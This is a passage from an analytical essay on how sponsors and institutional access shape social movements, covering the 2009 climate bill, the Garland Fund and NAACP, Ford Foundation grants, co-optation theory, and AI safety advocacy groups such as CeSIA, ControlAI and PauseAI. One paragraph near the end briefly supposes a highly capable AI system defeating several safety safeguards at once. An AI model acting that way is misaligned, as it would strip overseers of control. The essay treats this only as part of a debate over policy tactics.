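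Skocpol also thinks that USCAP's members bargained on unequal terms. A company could negotiate a favourable bill inside the partnership and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups could not openly demand a tougher bill without wrecking the deal, and they needed a deal more than the companies did. They therefore kept conceding free permits. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010.

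Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had spent two years building organisations in dozens of states. It campaigned for a government-run insurance plan, which it did not get, but when the bill nearly collapsed in January 2010 its members pressed wavering Democrats to pass it. The coalition too relied on a foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave $27 million of its $47 million. The climate funders spent far more, so Skocpol's complaint is really about what they spent it on.

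Health reform is not a close match, however, because Democrats could pass it without a single Republican, so the coalition only had to keep Democrats united. After January 2010 they had 59 senators. If about 17 per cent of them had opposed a climate bill, the same share as in the House, 49 would have remained, and the bill would have needed 11 Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Pressure on Democrats could have reduced that number, but not to zero. Senate insiders also told Skocpol and a colleague that the health coalition had made little difference. They may have been reluctant to credit outsiders, but Skocpol is still partly inferring that the coalition had influence.

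Eric Pooley, who wrote a history of the climate campaign and then joined EDF, defended USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that USCAP was only one part of a plan to combine inside and outside pressure, that it had ended business's veto over climate laws, and that it was the main reason the House passed the bill. He said the outside part failed because there was too little time, President Obama put health care first, and oil companies joined the fight after the House vote. But Pooley was defending his employer's strategy, and his book quotes an aide to one of the bill's authors as saying that the bill would not have passed the House without the White House. Pooley also conceded that many groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them. That supports Skocpol's argument, because the concessions that kept companies in the partnership had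 made the bill harder to campaign for.

Others blamed the recession for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol replies that the House passed both the climate bill and the health care bill in the same bad economy. So the recession did not make a climate bill impossible, but it could still have reduced support in the Senate. It probably hurt the climate bill more than the health care bill, because people who fear losing their jobs have more reason to want health insurance and less reason to accept higher electricity bills.

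In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, David Roberts thought the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy. But he agreed with Skocpol that it failed mainly because the Republican Party had moved to the right, so companies could no longer deliver its votes. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol answered that senators had partly chosen the rules themselves. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democrats had voted to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes. Pressure from their own voters might have changed that, though voters in coal states might equally have pressed their senators to oppose the legislation.

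The replies weaken Skocpol's explanation of why this bill failed more than they weaken her criticism of the strategy. A mass movement might not have saved the bill in 2010. But the environmental groups relied entirely on allies who had little to lose by leaving, and they had no other source of pressure when those allies could not persuade the Senate.

### Attacking companies and working with them

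Environmental groups also deal with companies directly, and the evidence there depends less on one dramatic episode. Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025), in *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, studied 500 large American firms and 136 environmental organisations. Activists had confronted some of the firms over climate issues, for example with protests or lawsuits, and had collaborated with others. Odziemkowska and Zhu compared both groups with similar firms that had experienced neither. They measured the number and type of patents for technologies such as pollution control and alternative energy between 1988 and 2012.

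Firms patented more climate-related inventions after environmental groups confronted them, mostly in areas close to what they already knew how to do. When firms collaborated with the groups, their later patents combined knowledge from more distant fields. In *When opposites attract*, from the Rotman School of Management, Kate Odziemkowska suggests that managers treat protesters as an early sign of what customers will want, while a partner organisation brings expertise the firm lacks. Walmart, for instance, worked with EDF on solar energy in 2007 and later patented a solar heating system.

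The effects appear to be modest. An earlier version of the study, *Friend or Foe*, estimated that confronted firms applied for 7 per cent more patents on the issue the following year, and that collaborating firms had 12 per cent more novel ones. Católica Lisbon, a business school, gives the example of Chevron, which went from an average of 18 green patents a year to 30 in 2010, after Greenpeace had targeted it. Seven per cent of 18 is about one patent, so most of Chevron's increase probably had other causes. Activists may also target a company because they have heard that it is ready to change. Matching firms on their past patents and relations with activists reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Finally, patents reduce emissions only if somebody uses the inventions.

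When collaboration came after confrontation, both effects were weaker. Odziemkowska and Zhu think that some firms may want a respectable partner more to repair their reputation than to learn. The weaker effects are a problem for the common advice that radicals should attack a company so that moderates can negotiate with it. But this result is an average, and there are counterexamples. In the late 1980s, activists campaigned against McDonald's foam packaging and mailed it back to the company. McDonald's then began working with EDF, and within months announced that it would stop using foam boxes for its hamburgers.

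Collaboration can also protect a company from other activists. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) used data on the same 136 organisations and 600 firms and found that firms faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits after collaborating with a group that was well connected in the movement or known for mobilising its grassroots. If confrontation makes firms innovate, a group that accepts a partnership may reduce the pressure from others, even if it gets little in return. The radical flank experiments on climate groups could not have detected this because they measured public support.

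### What survived after 2025

Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The act subsidised clean energy instead of capping emissions, and it passed without any Republican votes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Outsiders had helped to put the issue on the Democrats' agenda, most visibly when young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018. But Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Chuck Schumer of New York settled the final text in private.

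Many supporters expected the law to last because much of the new investment was going to Republican districts, where companies and their representatives would want to protect it. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans signed a letter opposing full repeal. In July 2025, however, almost every House Republican voted for a budget law that ended the tax credit for electric cars that September and left new wind and solar projects little time to qualify for theirs. As in 2009, reformers had counted on business to hold Republican votes, and it could not. Industry lobbying still had some effect, since credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy largely survived, and a few Republican senators won wind and solar developers extra time.

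The president made other reversals without a vote in Congress. On his first day in office, Donald Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The following month, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court. The Clean Air Act is still in force, but the EPA now interprets it differently.

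Partisanship may explain better than either campaign's methods why the 1970 Act outlasted the 2022 law. The 1970 Act had almost unanimous support in both parties, while the 2022 law passed the Senate by one vote and fell to an equally narrow majority. A new administration can also reverse an agency's decision more easily than a statute, whoever campaigned for it. These cases therefore do not show that gains won through insiders fail to last.

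In 2017 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and tried to repeal the 2010 health reform law. Crowds filled local meetings to defend it, and the last attempt failed in the Senate by a single vote. No comparable crowds turned out for clean energy tax credits in 2025. By 2017, though, millions of people had been insured under the health law for three years, while many of the factories the climate law was meant to pay for had not yet opened by 2025.

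## How money and access turn into control

Sponsor control is a sponsor's power to decide a cause's aims, tactics or spokespeople. A sponsor can have this power without intending to use it. The environmental groups in the climate partnership of 2007 held back from demanding a tougher bill, although their corporate partners had no right to give them orders.

### The steps from help to control

Outside help is risky for a group that could not replace it. According to Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), before 1922 the NAACP had never received a foundation grant or a gift of $1,000 or more, because wealthy donors thought it too radical. It relied mainly on members' contributions and rarely managed to raise money for anything large. A foundation that offers such a group a big grant has power over it even before either side mentions conditions.

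Channelling, the selection of moderate groups that Jenkins and Eckert described, can change a movement's direction while every group in it stays the same.

Conditions on a grant are easier to see, but a group can sometimes get round them. Suppose a group splits $100,000 of its own money equally between lawsuits and organising, and a foundation then gives it $50,000 for lawsuits only. The group can move $25,000 of its own money from lawsuits to organising and end up with $75,000 for each, as if the grant had come without conditions. But if the grant is $300,000, the group can put at most its own $100,000 into organising, so at least three-quarters of its budget goes on lawsuits. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, the legal historian John Witt (2025) argues that tax rules favouring litigation change a movement's methods only if it regards lawsuits and other methods as substitutes.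 His argument is plausible for modest subsidies, but not for a restricted grant much larger than the group's other income.

Grants also pay for professional staff, who usually draft the group's plans. Because their salaries depend on the sponsor renewing the grant, they may stop proposing things the sponsor would dislike. Lord Arran publicly asked gay men to behave quietly, but a sponsor may get similar restraint without asking when a grant is due for renewal. Self-censorship is the hardest of these steps to prove, because if staff never write a plan down, the archives hold no record of a sponsor refusing it.

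Meanwhile, the group may lose the supporters who could have replaced the sponsor, a danger that critics also saw in Norway's state-funded environmental groups. Suppose that 2,000 members each pay $50 a year and a sponsor gives $300,000 a year. The staff concentrate on the sponsor, and membership falls by 15 per cent a year. After five years, about 890 members remain, and they contribute about $44,000 a year. The sponsor's share of the group's income has risen from 75 to 87 per cent, although it has not increased its grant. If the sponsor leaves, the group has fewer than half its original members, and its staff may no longer know how to recruit more.

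### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist, uses the term "movement capture" for funders' use of financial leverage to change a movement organisation's agenda. Her main example is the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the ACLU, persuaded him to accept the money and give it away. The fund began work in 1922 with a board of liberals, socialists and Communists. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, was its only black director. Garland told the board not to use promises or conditions to control the groups it funded, and at first the board only responded to applications.

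At that time the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. It lobbied for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but not the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob was unfair. The Fund's first two grants to the NAACP, $2,500 in October 1922 and $865.50 the following January, paid to publicize the anti-lynching bill.

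By 1929 the Fund was running down its money, and its directors were unhappy with what they had achieved. The treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project excited them. On 14 May the board agreed to stop accepting applications and to consider only projects sponsored by its own members or committees. Francis regards this as the turning point, because the Fund would now design programmes for other organisations to carry out.

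Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett formed the committee that planned the Fund's work on race. The campaign that the Fund eventually financed differed considerably from what Johnson had first advised.

| | Money | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Johnson's advice, 1924** | Not fixed | Publicity against lynching, a legal defence fund, help for black industrial workers and for farmers, and, last, fair funding for black schools |
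| **Committee's plan, October 1929** | $294,000–314,000 | Equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item |
| **Approved plan, May 1930** | $100,000 | Lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing |
| **Revised request, 1933** | $20,000 sought, $10,000 approved | Schools and interstate transport |
| **Houston's proposal, 1934** | $10,000 | Schools |

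Fighting racial violence was no longer an aim by the time the board approved the 1930 plan by six votes to five. The plan referred to racial violence only twice, both times briefly. One reference was to *Moore v. Dempsey*, which the committee cited as evidence that the NAACP used money well. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

The Depression then destroyed much of the Fund's wealth. Walter White, who had succeeded Johnson at the NAACP, protested the loss of the other aims. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, advised that $10,000 could not pay for two national campaigns, and chose schools over transport.

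Francis finds her most direct evidence of pressure in letters from March 1930. Ernst told White that his delay in sending figures was harming the proposal. White asked Johnson for advice, and Johnson replied that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours". White then offered to give Ernst whatever he wanted if Ernst would say what it was. When White sent a draft, he said he had followed Ernst's suggestions and had "no pride of authorship".

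Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940, about eleven a year, and coded them for four subjects: labour, education, voting and criminal justice. She counted phrases such as "mob violence" and "accused of murder" as criminal justice. She read the passages instead of relying on a word search so that she could exclude irrelevant uses, such as "union" meaning marriage. Racial violence got the most attention in every year up to 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

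The timing fits Francis's account, but the minutes aren't evidence of who wanted the change, since any board would talk more about schools once it had money to sue them. The board may instead have changed its focus because lynching had become less urgent. Witt (2022) reports in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that NAACP leaders believed their advertisements had sharply reduced the number of lynchings in the mid-1920s. But the board kept discussing racial violence more than anything else for several years afterwards, which favours Francis's explanation.

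### Who redirected whom

Steven Teles, another political scientist, attributes such changes to organisational maintenance, a less sinister explanation. Public interest groups have to raise money to survive, so they adapt their programmes to what donors will support. On this view, the NAACP made a sensible choice in hard times by taking up a subject where its interests overlapped with the Fund's.

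Francis sees some merit in this explanation but considers it incomplete. In her view, it treats a black organisation's concession to white funders as ordinary strategy and ignores the racial inequality that made the concession necessary. Her objection is reasonable, but the two explanations agree on more than she suggests. In both, the NAACP went along because it needed the money. They differ on whether it would have chosen differently if it had been richer.

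Witt once argued that the NAACP had redirected the Fund. Many of the directors distrusted courts, which had usually sided with employers against unions. Over its life the Fund spent more than a quarter of its grants on publications and a fifth on workers' education, but only 3 per cent on the NAACP's litigation campaign. The one-vote margin in 1930 came from a fight with the board's Communist faction, which wanted to support groups demanding self-determination for black people in the South. Baldwin, the Fund's dominant director, sided with the Communists, so if the Fund captured the NAACP, it did so against his wishes.

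Witt also traces the schools plan to people at the NAACP. Du Bois had obtained a $5,000 grant from the Fund to study the spending gap between black and white schools in southern states. Johnson told his fellow directors that black Americans were the country's largest group of unorganised workers, and argued that better schools would help them join the labour movement. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, Witt (2025) uses this history to answer the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued that black Americans won *Brown v. Board of Education* when their interests happened to coincide with those of white Americans. Witt thinks that the NAACP's leaders deliberately looked for such overlaps because the country was nearly 90 per cent white.

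But Johnson's appeals to labour are weak evidence of what he wanted, because he was asking a labour-minded board for money. Du Bois's testimony is also hard to rely on, because he had a grievance over the grant. In June 1930 he complained that the Fund had carefully excluded his magazine, *The Crisis*, from it. White replied that he had asked for money for the magazine, but that the proposal to the board left it out.

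Some of Francis's evidence also has more than one explanation. In January 1930 White sent Johnson a list of the NAACP's activities that began with *Moore v. Dempsey* and did not mention education. Francis interprets this as a sign that White disapproved of the new plan. But Johnson had asked what the NAACP was doing for black workers, and the case had grown out of an attack on a meeting of a sharecroppers' union. The document she cites for the decision to start with schools is also a synopsis that Johnson wrote himself.

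There is therefore fairly good evidence that the Fund's priorities pushed lynching out of the plan. The evidence that it imposed the focus on schools is weaker, because Johnson helped write the plan and Houston made the final choice after the money had shrunk. Witt now calls this "mutual remaking" rather than capture by either side. The two organisations did learn from each other, but their relationship was unequal because the Fund could refuse the NAACP's plans, while the NAACP had no say over the Fund's other grants.

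### The problem of *Brown*

The redirected campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling that states could not segregate public schools. Francis writes that the ruling would never have happened without the Fund's money. That is hard to reconcile with the record. The Fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000, and the NAACP and its legal arm kept the campaign going for two decades with other resources. The money may still have mattered more than the amount suggests, because it came early. It paid for a legal plan by Nathan Margold, a young lawyer who advised attacking segregation itself instead of suing thousands of school districts one by one for equal funding.

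If Francis is right about both the capture and *Brown*, a funder's control helped to produce the most famous legal victory of the civil rights movement. Whether an organisation is captured therefore does not determine whether it wins. To show that the capture did harm, we would need to know what a better-funded campaign against racial violence would have achieved. The NAACP did not abandon that campaign. The House passed anti-lynching bills in 1937 and 1940, but both died in the Senate, where southern members could block them. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. More money might have changed this, but the NAACP could not have bought the votes of southern senators.

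*Brown* had mixed results. Witt notes that nearly 40,000 black teachers lost their jobs over 25 years because of desegregation, and that American schools have been growing more segregated for decades. These results matter to whether education was the right choice, but the NAACP might have got the same results if it had chosen education freely.

A person can think *Brown* was worth having and still object to how the plan came about. Black Americans faced the danger of lynching, and a mostly white board had a large say in whether their main organisation made it the top priority. In an earlier essay, Francis (2015) advised foundations to learn about the communities where their grantees work and to support the goals those grantees already have.

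### Ford's civil rights grants

Movement capture doesn't necessarily make a movement more moderate. The Garland Fund was well to the left of the NAACP, and Garland complained that its grants to the NAACP were not radical enough. The Ford Foundation's civil rights grants between 1965 and 1970 pushed toward moderation, the more familiar direction.

Before Ford expanded these grants, its programme officer Christopher Edley visited King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), CORE and SNCC. He judged that none could give the movement steady, "reasonable" leadership. SNCC never received money from Ford, and the SCLC and CORE got one programme grant each.

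The $230,000 SCLC grant paid for leadership training for black ministers, including a week in Miami for 150 of them in February 1968. The SCLC was then planning the Poor People's Campaign, a mass protest in Washington. Ford sent Bryant George, a programme officer who was also a minister, to observe. He reported too much rhetoric, very poor planning and no continuous evaluation, all faults an administrator would notice. In a separate memo, described by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he took care to say that the protest was not on the meeting's agenda. He had asked King and several colleagues about their goals, and each gave the same answer.

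This is about as close as the records come to showing a grantee being careful in front of a funder. Ford's unease may have affected what the SCLC's leaders said in Miami, but the SCLC still went ahead with the protest that spring, after King's murder.

CORE's grant caused the Ford Foundation more trouble. Part of the money went to registering voters in Cleveland's black neighbourhoods in 1967, and that November the city elected Carl Stokes, the first black mayor of a major American city. Opponents accused the foundation of swinging the election. Some white supremacists had already called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the carmaker did not control the foundation. At congressional hearings on foundations in 1969, members questioned the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, about the grant.

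After politicians put pressure on the Ford Foundation, its staff decided that trying to moderate militant groups was not worth the trouble. By 1970 they were concentrating on litigation, and by 1976 Ford had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law. In an internal evaluation that year, Ford reasoned that a dollar spent on test cases achieved more than one spent on community development.

These grants only partly resemble the movement capture that Francis described, though the Rockefeller Archive Center likens the two. Ford changed how much money different parts of the movement had, but there is little sign that it changed the goals of its largest grantee, the National Urban League, which had worked on jobs and housing for decades before Ford paid it to do more.

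### Seats without power

An institution can also gain influence over a movement by offering positions to the movement's leaders. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming. Selznick wrote that an organisation co-opts people when it brings them into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to itself. In formal co-optation, it gives them a public role and some of the responsibility but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to people strong enough to damage it, often without admitting that it has done so.

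The Authority did both. Associations of local farmers helped run its fertiliser programme but had little say in policy. The state agricultural colleges and their ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, represented mainly better-off farmers and gained great influence over the Authority's farm policies. Selznick found that the Authority then came into conflict with other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers.

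Gamson uses "co-optation" to mean recognition without new advantages, which resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation. Selznick's informal co-optation can change the institution as much as the newcomers, but it requires the newcomers to have something the institution is afraid to lose. AIDS activists had this when they joined the committees on drug trials, because patients could make those trials worthless. The NAACP had only two of the five seats on its joint committee with the Garland Fund, and it had nothing comparable to withhold.

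### Organisation and disruption

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that recognition can weaken a movement even if nobody intends it to. Poor people have little to bargain with except disruption, such as strikes, riots and refusing to pay rent. Officials make concessions while the disruption lasts, but organisers use the excitement to build permanent organisations, which need money and recognition. Officials and donors provide both because they want somebody to negotiate with. The leaders then spend their time in meetings instead of spreading the disruption, and most of the support ends when the unrest does.

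Piven and Cloward had watched this happen in the National Welfare Rights Organization, which they had helped to found in the 1960s. They wanted it to encourage so many eligible people to claim benefits that the welfare system would break down and Congress would have to replace it, but its leaders preferred to recruit members and lobby. The organization had more than 20,000 paying members at its peak in 1969 and closed in 1975.

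Piven and Cloward had lost that dispute, so they were not neutral observers of it. William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler replied in 1984 that organisation often makes disruption possible. The Montgomery bus boycott, for instance, would have been much harder without the churches. The industrial unions of the 1930s kept much of what their strikes had won because their organisations could enforce contracts. Unrest also rarely lasts long, so leaders who turn to lobbying as it fades may be adapting to the decline rather than causing it. The National Welfare Rights Organization might have closed just as quickly if it had taken Piven and Cloward's advice.

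### The nuclear freeze

In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the American sociologist David Meyer studied the nuclear freeze campaign, which politicians absorbed mainly by agreeing with it. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to call for disarmament, and that autumn voters in eight states supported a freeze. Leading Democrats in Congress had already taken up the idea.

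In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, and amendments had weakened it enough that many supporters of new weapons could accept it. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with votes from some members who had just supported the freeze.

In Meyer's account, politicians used the popularity of the nuclear freeze to support ordinary arms control, a much more modest aim. Campaigners put more effort into lobbying and elections, and said less that set them apart from their allies. The movement was already shrinking by the time Walter Mondale, the 1984 Democratic presidential candidate, endorsed a freeze and lost 49 states.

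The freeze campaign still achieved something. Meyer thinks it helped push President Reagan back towards arms control, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But the arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, explains that treaty at least as well. Campaigners could reasonably disagree about whether their allies had betrayed the freeze or had obtained the only part of it they could get.

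### What activists mean by selling out

Disagreements like this are one reason some scholars distrust the word "co-optation". They object that it leads researchers to judge activists' authenticity by categories that have little to do with the activists' own experience, and they would prefer to keep morality out of the analysis. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) replies that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms and blame particular people for it. He proposes the concept of moral authenticity, meaning the importance people place on acting like the kind of person they want to be.

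The concept helps explain why disputes about access become so bitter. An ACT UP member who joined a government committee could see herself as someone who got drugs to patients, while a friend who stayed outside could see himself as someone who never made deals with officials. More evidence about drug trials might not have reconciled them, because they were also arguing about what kind of activist to be.

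A campaigner can feel authentic without being independent. After working with a sponsor for years, she may sincerely come to share its priorities and feel no conflict. Another may feel compromised by a meeting at which she conceded nothing. A researcher who wants to know whether a sponsor controls a movement therefore has to look at the movement's decisions and budgets as well as how its members feel.

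### When protesters refuse every party

Movements that fear co-optation sometimes refuse to deal with politicians. The sociologists Ann Mische and Tomás Gold studied twelve cases of mass protest against political parties in Europe, Asia and the Americas between 2008 and 2016. According to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, which helped fund the study, they found that ambitious politicians used the protesters' hostility to parties for their own purposes.

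There were four main outcomes. In Britain, Jeremy Corbyn challenged the leadership of an established party from within. In Spain, a new party, Podemos, appeared. In Argentina, opponents of the government formed new coalitions. In Brazil, an extreme populist, Jair Bolsonaro, rose to power. Mische and Gold attribute the differences to how strong a country's parties were as institutions, how united they were, and how many had a realistic chance of winning power.

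Brazil is the most worrying example. The protests of June 2013 began over bus fares, and some marchers shouted at others to put away their party flags. Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, won the presidency in 2018 by presenting himself as the enemy of the political establishment. But a deep recession and a huge corruption scandal came in between, and either could have discredited the main parties without the protests.

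Mische and Gold take their findings as a warning to protesters who reject parties instead of negotiating with them. The warning is sensible, but the twelve cases can't show that negotiating would have worked better, because all involved protests against parties. Protesters who dislike the existing parties may also gain access by supporting one of their own, as some did in Spain. Podemos attracted many people from the protests of 2011 and entered government in 2020.

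### Four tests of a sponsor's control

Since refusing help is not enough to avoid control, a group needs a way to tell which help is dangerous. It can start by finding out who set the demand, comparing what the group wanted before the sponsor arrived with what it asks for now, as one can with Johnson's advice of 1924 and the Garland Fund's plan of 1930. A change does not prove capture, since people may learn that their first idea was impractical. It is more suspicious if the members never had a chance to reject the new demand, or if nobody in the group can give a reason for it that would still hold without the grant.

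The more a sponsor risks by helping a movement, the further that sponsor is likely to go for it. Members of the House could vote for a freeze resolution at almost no political risk and then vote for a new missile. Humphry Berkeley risked his seat for homosexual law reform, and believed that he had lost it as a result. Support that carries a risk is usually more sincere, but it is not necessarily safer for the movement, because a politician who has risked her career on a bill has good reason to want control over the protesters who might embarrass her.

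Whether the group could survive the sponsor's exit depends partly on its savings, income and spending. A group that spends $40,000 a month, receives $10,000 a month from its members and has $200,000 in the bank would last less than seven months without its sponsor. If finding a new sponsor takes a year, the group can't risk a quarrel with its current one. If it could cut its spending to $25,000 a month, it would last more than thirteen months and could take that risk. The environmental law groups that Ford financed had recruited enough members to continue without it by the time it left. A group can depend on a single source of access in the same way. If its only contact is one friendly minister, it loses its access when the minister changes jobs.

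Finally, a promise is worth more to a movement that can enforce it. When the Garland Fund's investments collapsed, the NAACP had no way to collect the rest of its $100,000. A law that lets citizens sue, or a contract like those the farm workers won from the grape growers, gives people a remedy even after their allies have lost interest. Without one, a movement has to rely on its ability to protest again, which it may have lost if it let its membership shrink while the sponsor was paying. The disabled protesters who wanted the Section 504 regulations in 1977 had both a court ruling that the government must issue them and more than a hundred people willing to sleep in a federal office until it did.

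## AI safety advocacy inside and outside institutions

Disabled protesters and farm workers had to find allies inside institutions that had largely ignored them. AI safety advocates, by contrast, had hardly any public following for years, but many of them already worked in or near the companies building AI.

AI safety advocates want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, which many of them think could include human extinction. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than people that its makers could not control it. Some would settle for mandatory testing and reporting, some want an international agreement on "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and others want to pause development or ban superintelligence permanently.

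### A cause that began among insiders

*The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, describes a field in which researchers, executives and policymakers long talked mainly to one another. They feared that publicity would persuade others to race for superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the technology's danger, did help motivate the founding of OpenAI. Much of the field's early money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

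When a survey asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, one of their main complaints was that it was too insular. A 2025 Social Change Lab report on AI, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), similarly called most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The report suggested that social movements might suit such a fast-changing technology. That suggestion is harder to support than the description of the field, since there had been very little AI protest whose results anyone could study.

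Writers on AI safety define insiders and outsiders differently. Some reserve "insider" for employees of the AI companies, so that an independent expert who tests a company's models is an outsider. Others include anyone who works in government or regularly advises officials. ControlAI, a British campaign group that briefs MPs in private and then publishes the names of those who agree with it, could count as either. It most resembles the Homosexual Law Reform Society, an outsider group that used insider methods.

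### Private advice to a few officials

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued in 2026 that advocates undervalue private advice to officials. He estimated that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work, such as memos and letters written for a single policymaker, is invisible to the public.

Segerie chose this audience because the European Union's AI Act has already settled much of what the French parliament might have legislated on, and the president and ministers decide most of the rest. He would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade hundreds of deputies. He accepts that Britain is different, because its prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes force a government to act. International bodies such as the G7 are more like France, since they consist of governments.

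His method takes patience. An adviser finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or introducing an expert, even if the work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Months later, when a question closer to the adviser's own concern comes up, the official calls her. CeSIA worked this way on a questionnaire that the OECD runs for AI companies at the G7's request. Segerie says CeSIA got it to include questions about protecting whistleblowers and the point at which a system's risks become unreasonable.

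People who replied to Segerie raised two problems. The first is that mistakes in private work are harder to correct than those in public campaigns, which attract criticism. An official who receives a bad memo may just stop answering, and if only three or four officials matter, one clumsy adviser can ruin access for every other group without anyone learning why. The second is that trusted advisers are tempted to please officials, since the quickest way to lose an official's trust is to keep raising subjects he would rather avoid. Segerie agrees that an adviser who never says what she believes risks becoming a sycophant, but she must still judge how long she can wait before saying it.

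His measure of success, how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, has a similar weakness. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that CeSIA has adapted to the government.

### Plain warnings to hundreds of lawmakers

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, came from an AI safety company, but the group says it began its work in Parliament without contacts there. ControlAI says it tells lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words", and that many had never heard of it. Its staff email politicians, brief them and ask them to sign a public statement. They then ask those who sign to speak out and act in Parliament. Bluntness is less risky for ControlAI than for Segerie, because if it puts off one MP, it can approach hundreds of others.

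Segerie objects that the legislators who sign statements rarely have the power to act, and that the people with that power usually can't sign. He also thinks campaigners who demand a ban neglect smaller measures a government might adopt soon, such as mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

Part of this dispute is technical. Suppose each of three safeguards fails to stop a dangerous AI system one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand, and a fourth would reduce this to one in ten thousand. But if a very capable system can use the same skill to defeat them all, they fail together about one time in ten, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Segerie suspects that people who work with officials tend to expect independent failures, while campaigners for a ban expect the safeguards to fail together. If so, the two sides would still disagree about tactics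 even if they agreed about how parliaments work.

### A constituency for a pause

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its leaders argued in 2026 that a lobbyist can convince a politician without giving her any reason to act. At a conference PauseAI held in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but asked for more public support. If she had acted without that support, she would have used up political capital and annoyed a fast-growing industry, and few voters would have noticed. PauseAI wants to build that support by training volunteers who recruit people they know and then train other organisers. This applies Kollman's point about salience to a cause that many people support in polls but few raise with their representatives.

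PauseAI campaigns with very little money. It says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 while organising in more than 15 countries. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of funds in October, then received a donation that would sustain it for about two more months. It counted 300 people at a march in London in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest to date. A protest in San Francisco the following month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

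Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, fears that a mass movement would lose sight of extinction, its intended focus. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. A movement big enough to impress politicians would probably share the public's priorities, such as jobs, children's safety and data centres. PauseAI has already experienced some of this. One of its Australian directors estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. A sympathiser who attended the London march noticed that PauseAI's own speaker did not mention extinction.

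Other critics worry that better organised interests would take over any public support the movement built. For instance, AI companies could help write a treaty that exempted "safety research", then use the exemption to carry on while smaller rivals had to stop. PauseAI replies that it has one clear demand and can take its name away from any national branch that abandons that demand. This protects the organisation more than the treaty, because governments could weaken the text without PauseAI's permission.

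Its leaders have a better answer to the objection that they should not start a movement at all. They point out that public anger about AI is growing anyway, and that populist politicians and opponents of data centres are already organising it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American advocacy group, similarly argues that Congress will pass laws on AI whether or not the safety community takes part, and that organised constituencies will decide what those laws contain.

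### Working for the laboratories

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued against relying on insiders. She said that most people don't expect anyone to help build a technology in order to protect the world from it, so when safety researchers take jobs at laboratories, the public may conclude that the danger is small or that the researchers are insincere. She also thought that people who depended on a laboratory for their salary, or for access to its models, would gradually adopt its view of what was reasonable. Large foundation grants can lead to the same kind of self-censorship, which is hard to prove in both cases.

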